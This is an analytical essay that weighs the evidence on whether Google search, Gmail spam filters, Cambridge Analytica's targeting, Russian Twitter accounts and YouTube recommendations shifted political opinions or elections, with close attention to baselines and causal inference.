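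Epstein's position on intent has changed. In 2019 he told Kruzel, "I have never said that Google deliberately manipulated the 2016 election." In his 2023 testimony he said that Google had shifted the votes "using subliminal techniques", that its leaders had then resolved to stop Trump from winning again, and that they "made good on this promise" in 2020. He also predicted that, without monitoring, Google could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million votes in 2024.

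He responded to the charge that he lacks evidence by starting a monitoring project. Search results are personalised and vanish once the user closes the page, so his team records them on volunteers' computers. By the end of 2023 the panel had more than 13,000 registered voters in all 50 states. This is a sensible way to measure exposure, and better than having a researcher type queries into a fresh browser. But recording more pages does not settle which baseline to use or measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

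The team's handling of unwelcome data in 2016 is more troubling. The researchers excluded participants with Gmail accounts because they saw less biased results, and suggested that Google might have identified these people and sent them unbiased results on purpose. If unbiased results count as evidence of a cover-up, just as biased results count as evidence of manipulation, no result could count against the theory.

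Epstein also testified that Google ended its manipulation the day three senators wrote to complain. The letter was dated November 5, 2020, two days after the presidential election. Searches and news coverage change sharply after an election, and reminders to vote become pointless in most of the country, so a change in what Google displayed is weak evidence that the letter had an effect.

### Audits of what people see and choose

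Other researchers have recorded results through people's own browsers. *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of ...* describes an early study that collected political results pages and search suggestions in the month after Trump's inauguration. Robertson, Epstein's co-author in 2015, later led a larger study covering the 2018 and 2020 elections. It appeared in Nature in 2023, after a preprint titled *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022).

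His team compared the news sites in people's Google results with the sites they went on to visit, and found that people chose more partisan news than Google had shown them. Google's results differed between partisans, but the differences were small and inconsistent, and partly reflected people's search terms and who they were. The sites people chose to visit differed more consistently. On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), the news strong Republicans visited was about 0.1 further right than the news independents visited in both 2018 and 2020. The news strong Democrats visited was further left than independents' by 0.10 in 2018 and 0.03 in 2020.

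A browsing study, *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022), supports the same conclusion. The researchers measured how politically mixed each news site's audience was by the variance of its visitors' positions on a left–right scale from 0 to 10. The average variance was 3.59 for visits through Google Search and 2.92 for other visits, so Google brought somewhat more mixed audiences to news sites.

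These findings are evidence against the idea that Google puts users in partisan bubbles. They are weaker evidence against Epstein's main claim, because if Google pushed everyone's results slightly to the left, Republicans' and Democrats' results would move together and comparing them would not reveal the shift. Here too, ruling that out requires an outside baseline.

### Audits run to advance a cause

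Many people who test search engines already know what they want to find. Users of /pol/, a far-right board on the forum 4chan, run the same query on several search engines and post the results as proof that Google is hiding something. They often recommend the Russian search engine Yandex, whose results suit them better. Conspiracy-minded accounts on X with hundreds of thousands of followers spread similar comparisons. The practice extends beyond the far right. An account called "Use Yandex Search Engine for Anti-Zionist Searches" has more than 85,000 followers.

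Screenshots that compare two search engines may be genuine, and the engines do show users different results. These audits go wrong by treating the engine that agrees with the user as the uncensored baseline and by choosing queries selectively. Suppose a neutral search engine produces a lopsided page for one query in twenty. Someone who tries twenty unrelated queries has a 64% chance of finding at least one such page, and can then post only that one. An audit is far more informative if the auditor fixes the queries and baseline beforehand and publishes every result.

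### Gmail and the campaign emails

In the dispute over Gmail, researchers carefully measured a large difference in exposure. *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022) reports a sock-puppet audit, in which accounts with scripted behaviour record what a system does. The team, at North Carolina State University, opened 102 accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo and signed them up for emails from 236 candidates in the 2020 US elections. They collected 318,108 emails over five months.

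In the accounts that the researchers left untouched, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican emails to spam and 8.2% of Democratic ones. The other two services marked Democratic emails as spam more often, Outlook at 95.8% versus 75.4% for Republican emails, and Yahoo by a margin of 14 percentage points.

The two parties might write different kinds of email, so Iqbal and colleagues also compared emails that were similar in length, readability, links, capital letters or topic. Gmail's gap remained above 40 points in every comparison. They concluded that the sender's political affiliation appeared to play some role. The matching does not establish this, because it covered only the emails themselves. Spam filters may also weigh a sender's record, including how often recipients have reported its messages, and the researchers had no data on senders' records. They acknowledged that the filters might have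 learned from voters who marked campaign emails as spam, and wrote that they had "no reason to believe" the companies had created the biases deliberately.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether users' actions changed the filtering. Opening the emails made almost no difference. But after the researchers moved everything from the spam folder to the inbox five times, Gmail marked only 5.3% of Republican emails and no Democratic ones as spam. Doing the same in Outlook and Yahoo barely changed their filtering. Gmail's gap was therefore mostly limited to new accounts with no history. It could still matter, since few people look in their spam folders.

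Republican politicians widely quoted the 68% and 8% figures and usually left out the rest of the findings. Muhammad Shahzad, a co-author of the study, said in The Washington Post in May 2022 that this misrepresented the work, because the pattern changed dramatically once users told Gmail what they wanted.

### The complaints and the lawsuit

Republican committees complained to the Federal Election Commission that the filtering was an illegal contribution to the Democrats. The commission dismissed the complaint in January 2023. The Republican National Committee (RNC) had already sued Google, as Colvin and Liedtke reported in *Is Google sending Republican fundraising emails to your spam folder?* (2022). According to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters*, the lawsuit relied on the North Carolina figures.

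The RNC's own evidence was the timing of the filtering, which does little to show whether the filter was politically motivated. The RNC alleged that Gmail diverted its emails for a short period each month from February to September 2022, and Courthouse News' *RNC asks to reboot email discrimination case against Google* (2025) reports that this tended to happen at the end of the month. Campaigns raise a lot of money around month-end deadlines, which makes the timing look suspicious, but they also send more email then. Iqbal and colleagues had found that Gmail marked a larger share of campaign emails as spam in weeks when more of them arrived, for both parties, so a filter that reacts to bursts of email could produce the same monthly pattern as a politically motivated one.

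The district court dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in January 2026 without deciding whether the filter was biased (*Republican National Committee v. Google Inc*). The RNC could not sue under California's rules for carriers of messages or the state's law against discrimination by businesses, because it did not use Gmail. It also could not get an injunction, because it said the problem had stopped in October 2022.

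*Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, says that the evidence of partisan bias "has never been credible" and that Republican emails may simply have looked more like spam. That explanation is plausible, but the dismissal of the evidence is too sweeping, since the unequal rates were real, at least in new accounts. Regulators have not dropped the matter entirely. In August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, warned Google by letter that partisan filtering might break consumer protection law, though the letter did not establish that Google had done it.

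### Why unequal outcomes do not establish intent

A spam filter can treat two parties very differently even if it contains no information about parties. For example, a filter might send a campaign's emails to spam once more than 3 in 1,000 recipients report them. If 2 in 1,000 people report a typical Democratic campaign and 4 in 1,000 report a typical Republican one, most Republican emails will go to spam and most Democratic ones will not. The threshold turns a small difference in report rates into a large difference in how many emails go to spam. Republican campaigns may be reported more often because they bought worse mailing lists or sent more emails, or because Gmail's users lean Democratic.

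The results for the other services make it still harder to infer intent from the gap. Anyone who takes Gmail's results as proof that Google wanted to help the Democrats would also have to take Outlook's and Yahoo's as proof that their owners wanted to help the Republicans. It is more likely that the three filters treated emails differently because they were trained on different users' behaviour.

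This does not prove that Google was innocent. An engineer could have set the threshold knowing whom it would hurt, or managers could have learned of the gap and left it in place because they liked it. Evidence of either would have to come from internal messages, the filter's design records or tests that Google ran and ignored. The RNC never had the chance to obtain such records through its lawsuit, because the courts dismissed it before the stage when the two sides exchange evidence.

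## Cambridge Analytica and claims about the 2016 US election

Investigators of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, could search the company's internal records, unlike the Republicans who sued Google. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and over 300,000 documents, and reported its conclusions in a final letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020). Critics were right that the company took the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users, but their claim that it used the data to target voters by personality and swing the election has much weaker support.

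### The data and the boast

Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, created a Facebook personality quiz app that about 300,000 people used. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about users' friends, unless the friends had restricted this in their settings. Facebook estimated that the app gathered data on up to 87 million people. In June 2014 Kogan's company signed a contract to sell the data, or models built from it, to SCL Elections, part of the group that traded as Cambridge Analytica. Kogan's company eventually passed on data about roughly 30 million registered American voters.

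The ICO fined Facebook £500,000. Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes* reported that the US Federal Trade Commission approved a $5 billion fine.

Critics' claim that Cambridge Analytica swung votes came partly from the company's own sales pitch. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) recounts that its chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted the company's supposed success at getting voters to switch candidates by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities.

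The ICO found that Cambridge Analytica staff had used free, widely used software, tried several standard models on each dataset and kept the most accurate. These models had some success with the people whose data they were trained on, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. The company advertised "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought may have been an exaggeration. A list of its data from September 2015 included 570 data points on Facebook likes and 10 on personality, for 30 million people. Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the models and worried about what their bosses were saying in public.

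The ICO suspected that the company had used some of the data in the 2016 presidential campaign, but could not determine whether any particular data was used in any particular part of a campaign. It did find evidence that the company had applied similar personality models to Republican National Committee data.

Some newspapers treated the letter as an exoneration. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected that the letter was limited in scope and answered specific questions from a parliamentary committee. The objection is fair, since a data protection regulator has no reason to measure how people voted. American investigators did not fill the gap. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported that it could not obtain the company's communications because the British authorities had seized them. According to a UK Parliament transcript, the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, told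 MPs that the Senate committee had never asked her office for them.

### How personality targeting is supposed to work

Personality targeting starts with people who have taken a personality test and shared their Facebook likes. An analyst works out which likes go with which traits, then uses those links to estimate the traits of people who never took the test. The campaign then writes a version of its message for each personality type. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* cites research finding that, with 300 likes, an algorithm can judge someone's personality more accurately than their spouse can.

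Prediction errors quickly reduce the benefit of matching messages to personality, however. Suppose half of all voters are introverts and half are extraverts, and a campaign has one message for each. Assigning messages by coin toss would give 50% of voters the matching message, and perfect knowledge would give it to all of them. A model that is right 65% of the time would deliver only 30% of the possible gain (15 of 50 percentage points). Even that gain would help the campaign only if matching makes a message more persuasive.

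Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, tested this with real advertisements on Facebook. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected them by a single page they had liked. People who liked the science fiction series *Stargate*, for instance, tended to be introverts. The first campaign sold cosmetics to women, with some advertisements written for introverts and others for extraverts. The second promoted a crossword app to people high or low in openness, a preference for novelty over convention. In both campaigns, each audience saw some advertisements that matched its personality and some that did not.

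| Audience | Purchases or installs per 100,000 people reached, matching advertisement | Mismatching advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics, introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Cosmetics, extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app, low openness | 956 | 415 |
| Crossword app, high openness | 478 | 537 |

In the cosmetics campaign, people who saw a matching advertisement were 1.54 times as likely to buy. But the campaign reached 3.1 million people and led to only 390 purchases, so matching added about one purchase for every 19,000 people reached. Matching made no difference to clicks.

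Mismatched advertisements are also an odd baseline, because no sensible campaign would deliberately send extraverts the version for introverts. A campaign would more realistically send everyone the better of the two advertisements. By the rates in the table, showing all the women the introverts' version would have produced about 13.6 purchases per 100,000, compared with 15.1 for matching. Matching then has an advantage of 11% rather than 54%, and the 11% could easily be due to chance. For the crossword app, sending everyone the low-openness version would have done slightly better than matching.

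The third campaign, for a puzzle game with a mostly introverted audience, did use a realistic baseline. Matz and colleagues compared the company's standard advertisement with one written for introverts, and installs rose from 0.32% to 0.37% of the people reached. With only one audience, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from matching rather than from a better advertisement. The researchers' further analyses suggested that better writing was not the whole explanation.

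### Who saw which advertisement

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic objection in a 2018 letter to the journal that published the study. Facebook tries to show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond to it, rather than assigning advertisements at random. Two advertisements aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different kinds of people within it.

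Suppose regular buyers of cosmetics purchase at a rate of 0.06% and everyone else at 0.006%, whatever the advertisement says. If regular buyers made up 17% of the people who saw matching advertisements and 7% of those who saw mismatching ones, the purchase rates would be 0.015% and 0.010%. The difference in audiences would then produce about the gap that Matz and colleagues found, without any persuasion.

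Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. The first campaign gives this some support, because the system would have had to find better customers for the matching advertisement among both introverts and extraverts. The original paper adjusted for age in the first campaign, and for age and gender in the second, but people of the same age and gender can still differ in how much they shop. In the crossword campaign, 18,210 people in the low-openness audience saw the matching advertisement and 8,926 saw the other one. Unequal budgets or the delivery system could have caused this difference.

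Facebook's later tools for comparing advertisements still have this problem. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) summarises a study that demonstrated this kind of uneven delivery in a real test. Advertisers can still use such tests to learn which advertisement will sell more on the same platform, but not to establish that its wording is the reason.

Kosinski told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that this kind of targeting was "effective as a tool of digital mass persuasion". The campaigns make that plausible for advertising cosmetics and phone games, but changing someone's vote is a different task.

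### Tests with political messages

Studies of political messages disagree, partly because they use different baselines. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon and colleagues found that people rated political advertisements as slightly more persuasive when the advertisements matched their own level of openness. Follow-up experiments in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* found that a warning did not remove this difference. This suggests that the advantage, where it exists, does not depend on secrecy. However, these ratings do not show whether the advertisements would change how people vote.

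Other experiments compared tailored messages with the best single message for everyone. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages using demographic and political details about their readers. The messages changed opinions, but the tailored ones did no better than the best untailored one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports that AI-written messages shifted opinions by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no evidence that tailoring added to the effect. Neither experiment tailored messages quite as Cambridge Analytica said it did, but both used the comparison a campaign would care about. The review *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) concludes that microtargeted messages rarely beat the single most persuasive message.

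### What campaigns achieve in real elections

Even a good message has little effect late in a general election. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled 40 field experiments on letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising, and added nine of their own. In the last two months before a general election, the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Their best guess was that campaign contact persuades about 1 in 800 voters, and they thought the evidence could support a figure of 1 in 175 at most.

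Contact many months before an election often changed people's preferences at first, but the effect had faded by election day. Campaigns did persuade voters in primaries and referendums, where party labels offer no guidance. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by the end of a general election, voters have already heard most of the arguments they care about and fall back on party loyalty.

An effect this small could still have mattered in 2016. Trump won by carrying Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, each by less than 0.8 percentage points, and Hillary Clinton would have needed all three to win. Wisconsin's margin was 0.77 points. Since each switched vote changes the margin by two, contacting every voter in the state would have shifted it by 0.25 points on the best guess and 1.1 points on the optimistic figure. The experiments therefore make a decisive effect unlikely but don't rule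 it out, and Kalla and Broockman had less evidence about online advertising than about other kinds of contact.

*What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017) also describes targeting that worked. It reports that the canvassing organisation Working America ran early experiments to see which voters responded to its message, and then concentrated on similar people. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition. Working America found persuadable voters by measuring who changed their minds, which Cambridge Analytica is not known to have done.

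### Six weeks without political advertisements

A large experiment during the 2020 election provided some of the missing evidence on online advertising. It was part of a wider collaboration between Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and outside academics. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. For the six weeks before the election, Meta replaced all political advertisements in the feeds of a random subset with other advertisements. For another group on Facebook, it removed only the political advertisements targeted with the advertiser's own data, such as lists of supporters or visitors to the campaign's website.

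Democratic advertisements went mostly to Democrats and Republican ones to Republicans, and 46% of the presidential advertisements asked for donations, while 26% tried to persuade. This suggests that the campaigns were not mainly trying to convert undecided voters. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout, opinions of Trump or vote choice. Removing only the targeted ones also had no detectable effect, once the researchers had allowed for the number of outcomes they tested.

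Some of these results are very precise. The experiment could rule out an effect on opinions of Trump larger than 0.024 standard deviations, but its estimate for votes is less conclusive. It estimates that Facebook's political advertisements brought each party about 2 net votes per 100 of its own supporters who used the site, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 4.2. The upper end is several times Trump's margin in Wisconsin. The two parties' advertisements would partly cancel each other out, but a campaign with a large advantage in advertising might gain something. Allcott and colleagues note that the results are compatible with a good return on the money because the advertisements were cheap.

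The working-paper version of *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* discloses that Meta paid for the research, but the lead academics had the final say over the text and its publication. A bigger limitation for the Cambridge Analytica case is that the 2020 campaigns were not using the company's personality profiles, and most voters had already made up their minds about Trump. The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that Facebook advertising easily changes people's political opinions, but it cannot show what Cambridge Analytica's advertisements did in 2016.

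### Russian accounts on Twitter

A related accusation was that social media accounts run from Russia had helped to elect Trump. Exposure to these accounts is well documented. The Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government, ran accounts that posed as Americans. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian state-sponsored content over two years. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* that 32 million American Twitter users could have seen such posts over eight months.

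These posts were spread unevenly across users. Eady and colleagues surveyed 1,496 Twitter users in April 2016, interviewed them again before the election and asked afterwards how they had voted. They also collected the posts of every account these people followed. Just 1% of the respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans, who least needed persuading to vote for Trump, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the final month, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

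The researchers then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their positions on eight policy issues, their ideology, their view of how far apart the candidates were, or their choice of candidate. They found no meaningful relationship. For vote choice, the estimated change was 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points toward him.

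Even an effect at the top of that range would have been too small to change the result in Wisconsin, although the figure is close to Trump's margin there. Only about 21% of American adults used Twitter, so if 0.78% of those users had switched from Clinton to Trump, the margin across the whole electorate would have moved by about 0.3 points (0.78 × 2 × 0.21).

That calculation is reassuring only if the correlation reflects cause and effect, and Eady and colleagues stress that it may not. Nobody assigned the posts at random. If the people who saw the most posts were drifting away from Trump for other reasons, and the posts pulled them back, the two effects could have cancelled out and produced the same null result. Comparing each person's earlier and later answers removes fixed differences between people, but it does not solve this problem. The study also offers little evidence of how the posts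 would have affected undecided voters, because exposure was so concentrated among strong Republicans.

For most of the policy and polarisation questions, the researchers could rule out only relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations, equivalent to about ten percentage points in an evenly split vote. They also studied only Twitter, so their results do not cover Facebook or the hacking and leaking of documents. They suggest that the Russian campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked.

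### Which parts of the accusation hold

Cambridge Analytica's intent is clear, because the company openly sold psychological persuasion. The people it targeted were probably unaware of this, since most people in the data had never used Kogan's app. Their exposure is only partly established, because investigators could not trace the data to particular advertisements. Nobody has measured the effect of the company's advertisements on voters, so there is no direct evidence that the advertisements changed votes, let alone the result. Research on other campaigns suggests that any effect was probably small.

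The privacy violation made the claim of mass persuasion seem much better supported than it was. A company would have wanted the data just as much, and boasted just as loudly, whether its method was powerful or useless. The data and the boasts are therefore very weak evidence that the targeting worked.

Parts of the story have also persisted despite being directly contradicted. In 2020, the ICO found that Cambridge Analytica took no part in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some initial enquiries about UK Independence Party data. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, published in 2024, still lists the Vote Leave campaign among those the company was involved in.

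## YouTube recommendations and radicalization

Critics of YouTube claimed that its recommendation system was changing people's politics without anyone having planned it, whereas Cambridge Analytica's critics accused the company of designing messages to change votes. The claim around 2018 was that a viewer could start with an ordinary video, keep accepting YouTube's suggestions, and arrive gradually at white nationalism or conspiracy theories, with their opinions shifting along the way.

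In a March 2018 New York Times article, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave the best-known version of the claim that YouTube's recommendations radicalize viewers. She said that YouTube recommended white supremacist videos after Trump rallies, left-wing conspiracy videos after Clinton videos, and ultramarathon videos after jogging videos, and wrote that it might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". A month earlier, The Wall Street Journal had reported that YouTube often recommended more extreme material that matched a user's political leaning. In 2019, Kevin Roose's *The Making of a YouTube Radical* told the story of Caleb Cain, who said that YouTube had drawn him into the far right. YouTube said that recommendations accounted for 70% of viewing time.

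*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu et al., 2025) distinguishes filter bubbles from rabbit holes, which these stories tend to mix. In a filter bubble, the system offers people more of what they already agree with, and in a rabbit hole it also offers them increasingly extreme versions of it. Only the rabbit hole matches the step-by-step claim, and neither amounts to radicalisation unless the viewer's opinions change too.

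Cain's account is good evidence that he watched certain videos and changed his mind, but weaker evidence about the recommender's influence, because he cannot know what he would have found without it. Journalists also rarely profile people who saw the same suggestions and ignored them.

### Commenters who moved towards the far right

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) was the first large test. The researchers compared three groups of channels with one another and with large media channels. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcast hosts who discussed controversial subjects such as race and IQ. The "alt-lite" denied being white supremacist but flirted with white supremacist ideas, which the "alt-right" openly promoted. The researchers could not see what people watched, so they used 72 million comments to trace who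 had moved from one group to another.

Of the people who had commented only on videos from the two milder groups in 2017, and whom the researchers could still track in 2018, about 12% went on to comment on an alt-right video. That was more than 60,000 people, or roughly 5% of everyone in the starting group. Most of them commented on only one or two such videos. The rate among people who had started with media channels was less than half as high. About 40% of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the milder groups.

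This does not show that recommendations moved them. The hosts appeared on one another's programmes, so viewers could have followed a guest to their own channel. Others may have become interested in the far right elsewhere and then searched for it. The alt-right channels also published relatively little before 2016, so someone who had always held such views would have had few alt-right videos to comment on until then and would look like a convert afterwards. The analysis tracked only movement towards the alt-right. Without a count of those who moved the other way, it is hard to tell whether viewers were being drawn towards the alt-right or moving back and forth among similar channels.

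The team also collected over two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who clicked on them at random. Starting from an alt-lite channel and following five channel recommendations, this viewer reached an alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts. With video recommendations, this happened about once in 2,000 attempts, even though the simulation kept the viewer from moving to unrelated material. The recommendations were not personalised, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that it was hard to draw firm conclusions about the recommender's role from them.

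Other early research had similar limits. *Systematic review*, a 2022 overview of the field, reports that six of seven studies on extremist content implicated the recommender. In one, users could get from anti-extremist campaign videos to extremist ones in two clicks. Finding such a path doesn't show how many people take it, or whether they would have reached the same videos anyway.

### Bots that replay a real person's viewing

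To isolate what the recommender adds, researchers need a counterfactual for each viewer. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, constructed one with automated accounts:

1. They took a sequence of 120 videos that a real person had watched, from a panel of Americans whose desktop browsing the Nielsen company recorded in 2021 and 2022.
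2. Four bots, each logged in to its own account, watched the first 60 videos in order. YouTube then had the same viewing history for all four.
3. One bot went on to watch the person's other 60 videos. The other three followed only recommendations: the top "up next" suggestion, a random video from the sidebar, or a random video from the homepage.
4. The researchers compared how partisan the last 60 videos were for each bot.

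If recommendations pull people towards the extremes, the three bots that follow recommendations should end up further from the centre than the real person did. Suppose the person's later videos average 0.10 on a left–right scale. A bot average of 0.15 would suggest that the recommender pushes people outwards, and 0.05 would suggest that it pulls them towards the centre. An ordinary audit would report that both bots saw right-wing videos, and might blame the algorithm in both cases.

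Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran the experiment with 125 viewing histories, 93 of which contained a lot of far-right material. They scored each video by its channel, with zero as the centre and anything above 0.16 as far right. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched. The estimated baseline gap was 0.029 for "up next", 0.016 for the sidebar and 0.047 for the homepage, or between a tenth and three tenths of the distance from the centre to the far right. The gap was larger for people who had watched more far-right videos and small for centrists. It stayed the same as the bots watched more, whereas a rabbit hole should have taken them further from the centre with each step. A further experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

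A second experiment measured what the researchers call forgetting time. Bots watched a far-right viewer's videos and then switched to a centrist's. The sidebar adapted within about 30 videos, whether the bot had watched 30 or 120 far-right videos beforehand. Homepage recommendations also became moderate on average after about 30 videos, but a few far-right suggestions still appeared after 90, and they were more persistent when the bot had a longer far-right history. Someone trying to avoid this material would therefore keep seeing it on the page where most visits start.

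The method assumes that the real person's later viewing reflects their own preferences, but that person was also using YouTube with recommendations. If a homepage shows fifteen videos and one is far right, a bot choosing at random picks that video one time in fifteen, while a person might pick it every time. The method attributes the difference to the person, which is reasonable, but the person might have watched something milder if YouTube had never offered the video. Because the experiment compares real viewing with blindly following recommendations, it doesn't show what people would watch if YouTube had no recommender.

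It also cannot detect a slow change in taste. If years of recommendations had given someone a taste for far-right videos, that taste would already be reflected in the history that all four bots replayed.

The study also assumes that YouTube responds to the bots as it does to people, which may not be true because the bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days. The data exclude viewing on phones, and the results for the heaviest far-right viewers are based on only 17 histories. The evidence against a strong pull toward extreme videos is still good, because the gap was in the same direction for all three kinds of recommendation.

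### Audits that found more drift

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) reached a less reassuring conclusion in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, a much larger sock-puppet audit. They trained 100,000 accounts on 100 videos each, from very left-wing to very right-wing, and then had each account follow "up next" recommendations for 20 steps.

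YouTube clearly matched the accounts' politics. The first video on the homepage was very right-wing 65.5% of the time for very right-wing accounts, and very left-wing 58% of the time for very left-wing accounts. However, the recommendations hardly became more extreme. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average moved from 0.77 to 0.79 on the far right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the far left. Very right-wing accounts saw about 70% more very right-wing videos after one step than at the start, but only 37% more at the end of the trail. Because the increase came early and then shrank, it fits a filter bubble better than a rabbit hole.

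The more worrying result concerns 4,150 channels that the researchers classed as problematic. Their share of recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36% of the accounts encountered at least one. So many accounts can encounter one despite the small share because each step is another chance to do so. A 2% chance at each of 20 independent steps gives a 33% chance of at least one encounter. Centrist accounts were only somewhat less likely to encounter such a channel (32%) than very right-wing accounts (40%).

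The list is broad, though, and includes white nationalists and QAnon conspiracy theorists but also socialists, religious conservatives and the Intellectual Dark Web. Haroon and colleagues also compared each account with its own starting point, whereas Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared theirs with real viewers. Both could be right, because a viewer who follows every recommendation may see a few more fringe channels over time and still watch less partisan material than a committed partisan who chooses for themselves.

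Two 2026 papers on exposure extend these audits. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* examines YouTube's news recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign, which is useful because most of this research is American. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation* examines how tracking on other websites affects YouTube's recommendations.

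### Who watches extremist channels

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) directly recorded how often real people follow such recommendations, which bots can't show. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension log which videos they watched and what YouTube had recommended beside them.

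Only 6.1% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 15.4% watched one from a milder group that the researchers called alternative. People who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of the views of such channels. These subscribers watched an average of 14.6 minutes a week, while non-subscribers who saw any extremist video averaged about two seconds. Nearly half of the visits to extremist videos came from outside YouTube, for instance through links on other social media.

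Chen and colleagues also gave the rabbit hole a precise definition, with conditions that they added one at a time.

| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It was more extreme than the channel they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
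| They subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |
| The channel was extremist, not just alternative | 0.002% | 1.0% |

How common this appears depends heavily on the denominator. Visits in which someone followed a recommendation to an extremist channel without subscribing to anything similar made up 0.002% of all video visits, but 1% of participants made at least one. Only 6.1% of participants ever watched an extremist channel, so that 1% is about one in six of those who did. YouTube has over 250 million users in the United States, and 1% of them would be 2.5 million people, though most of them presumably watched a video and moved on.

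The definition also makes a successful rabbit hole hard to detect. If a recommendation leads someone to an extremist channel and they subscribe, that counts as one event, and everything they watch there afterwards counts as viewing by a subscriber.

People who scored high on hostile sexism in a 2018 survey spent more time on extremist channels in 2020. This suggests that the attitudes came first, but some of them may have been watching such channels before 2018. In Dartmouth's announcement of the study, Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, said that YouTube was still hosting the material for free and "funneling it to subscribers". That criticism is compatible with the finding that YouTube was leading few outsiders to it.

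### Changing the recommendations and measuring opinions

The studies so far measured what people or bots watched. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, a 2023 working paper by Liu, Baum and colleagues, also measured opinions. The researchers built a video site that resembled YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos and recommendations, and controlled which recommendations each participant saw. The working paper reported three experiments with 7,851 people, 6,044 of whom remained in the analysis after exclusions. The published version added a fourth experiment, which brought the total number of participants to 8,883.

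In those three experiments, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage and came back a week later to watch videos. After each video, they chose the next from four suggestions. Half of the participants saw two suggestions from each side. For the others, three of the four were from the same side as the video they had just watched. Participants with strong views started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from either side at random. The sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and participants then answered the same policy questions again.

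The slanted suggestions changed what people watched. Compared with people of the same politics who got balanced suggestions, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Picking at random would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so the mix of videos offered accounts for much of the change.

Liu and colleagues found that opinions hardly moved on an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Their experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, and most of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. For conservatives in the gun-control experiment, the 95% confidence interval extended no higher than 0.04, which is equivalent to 16% of people moving one step on every five-point question. The two exceptions were both in the third experiment, which was on the minimum wage. Slanted suggestions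 made conservatives 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. These effects did not appear in an earlier experiment on the same issue with participants from a different source.

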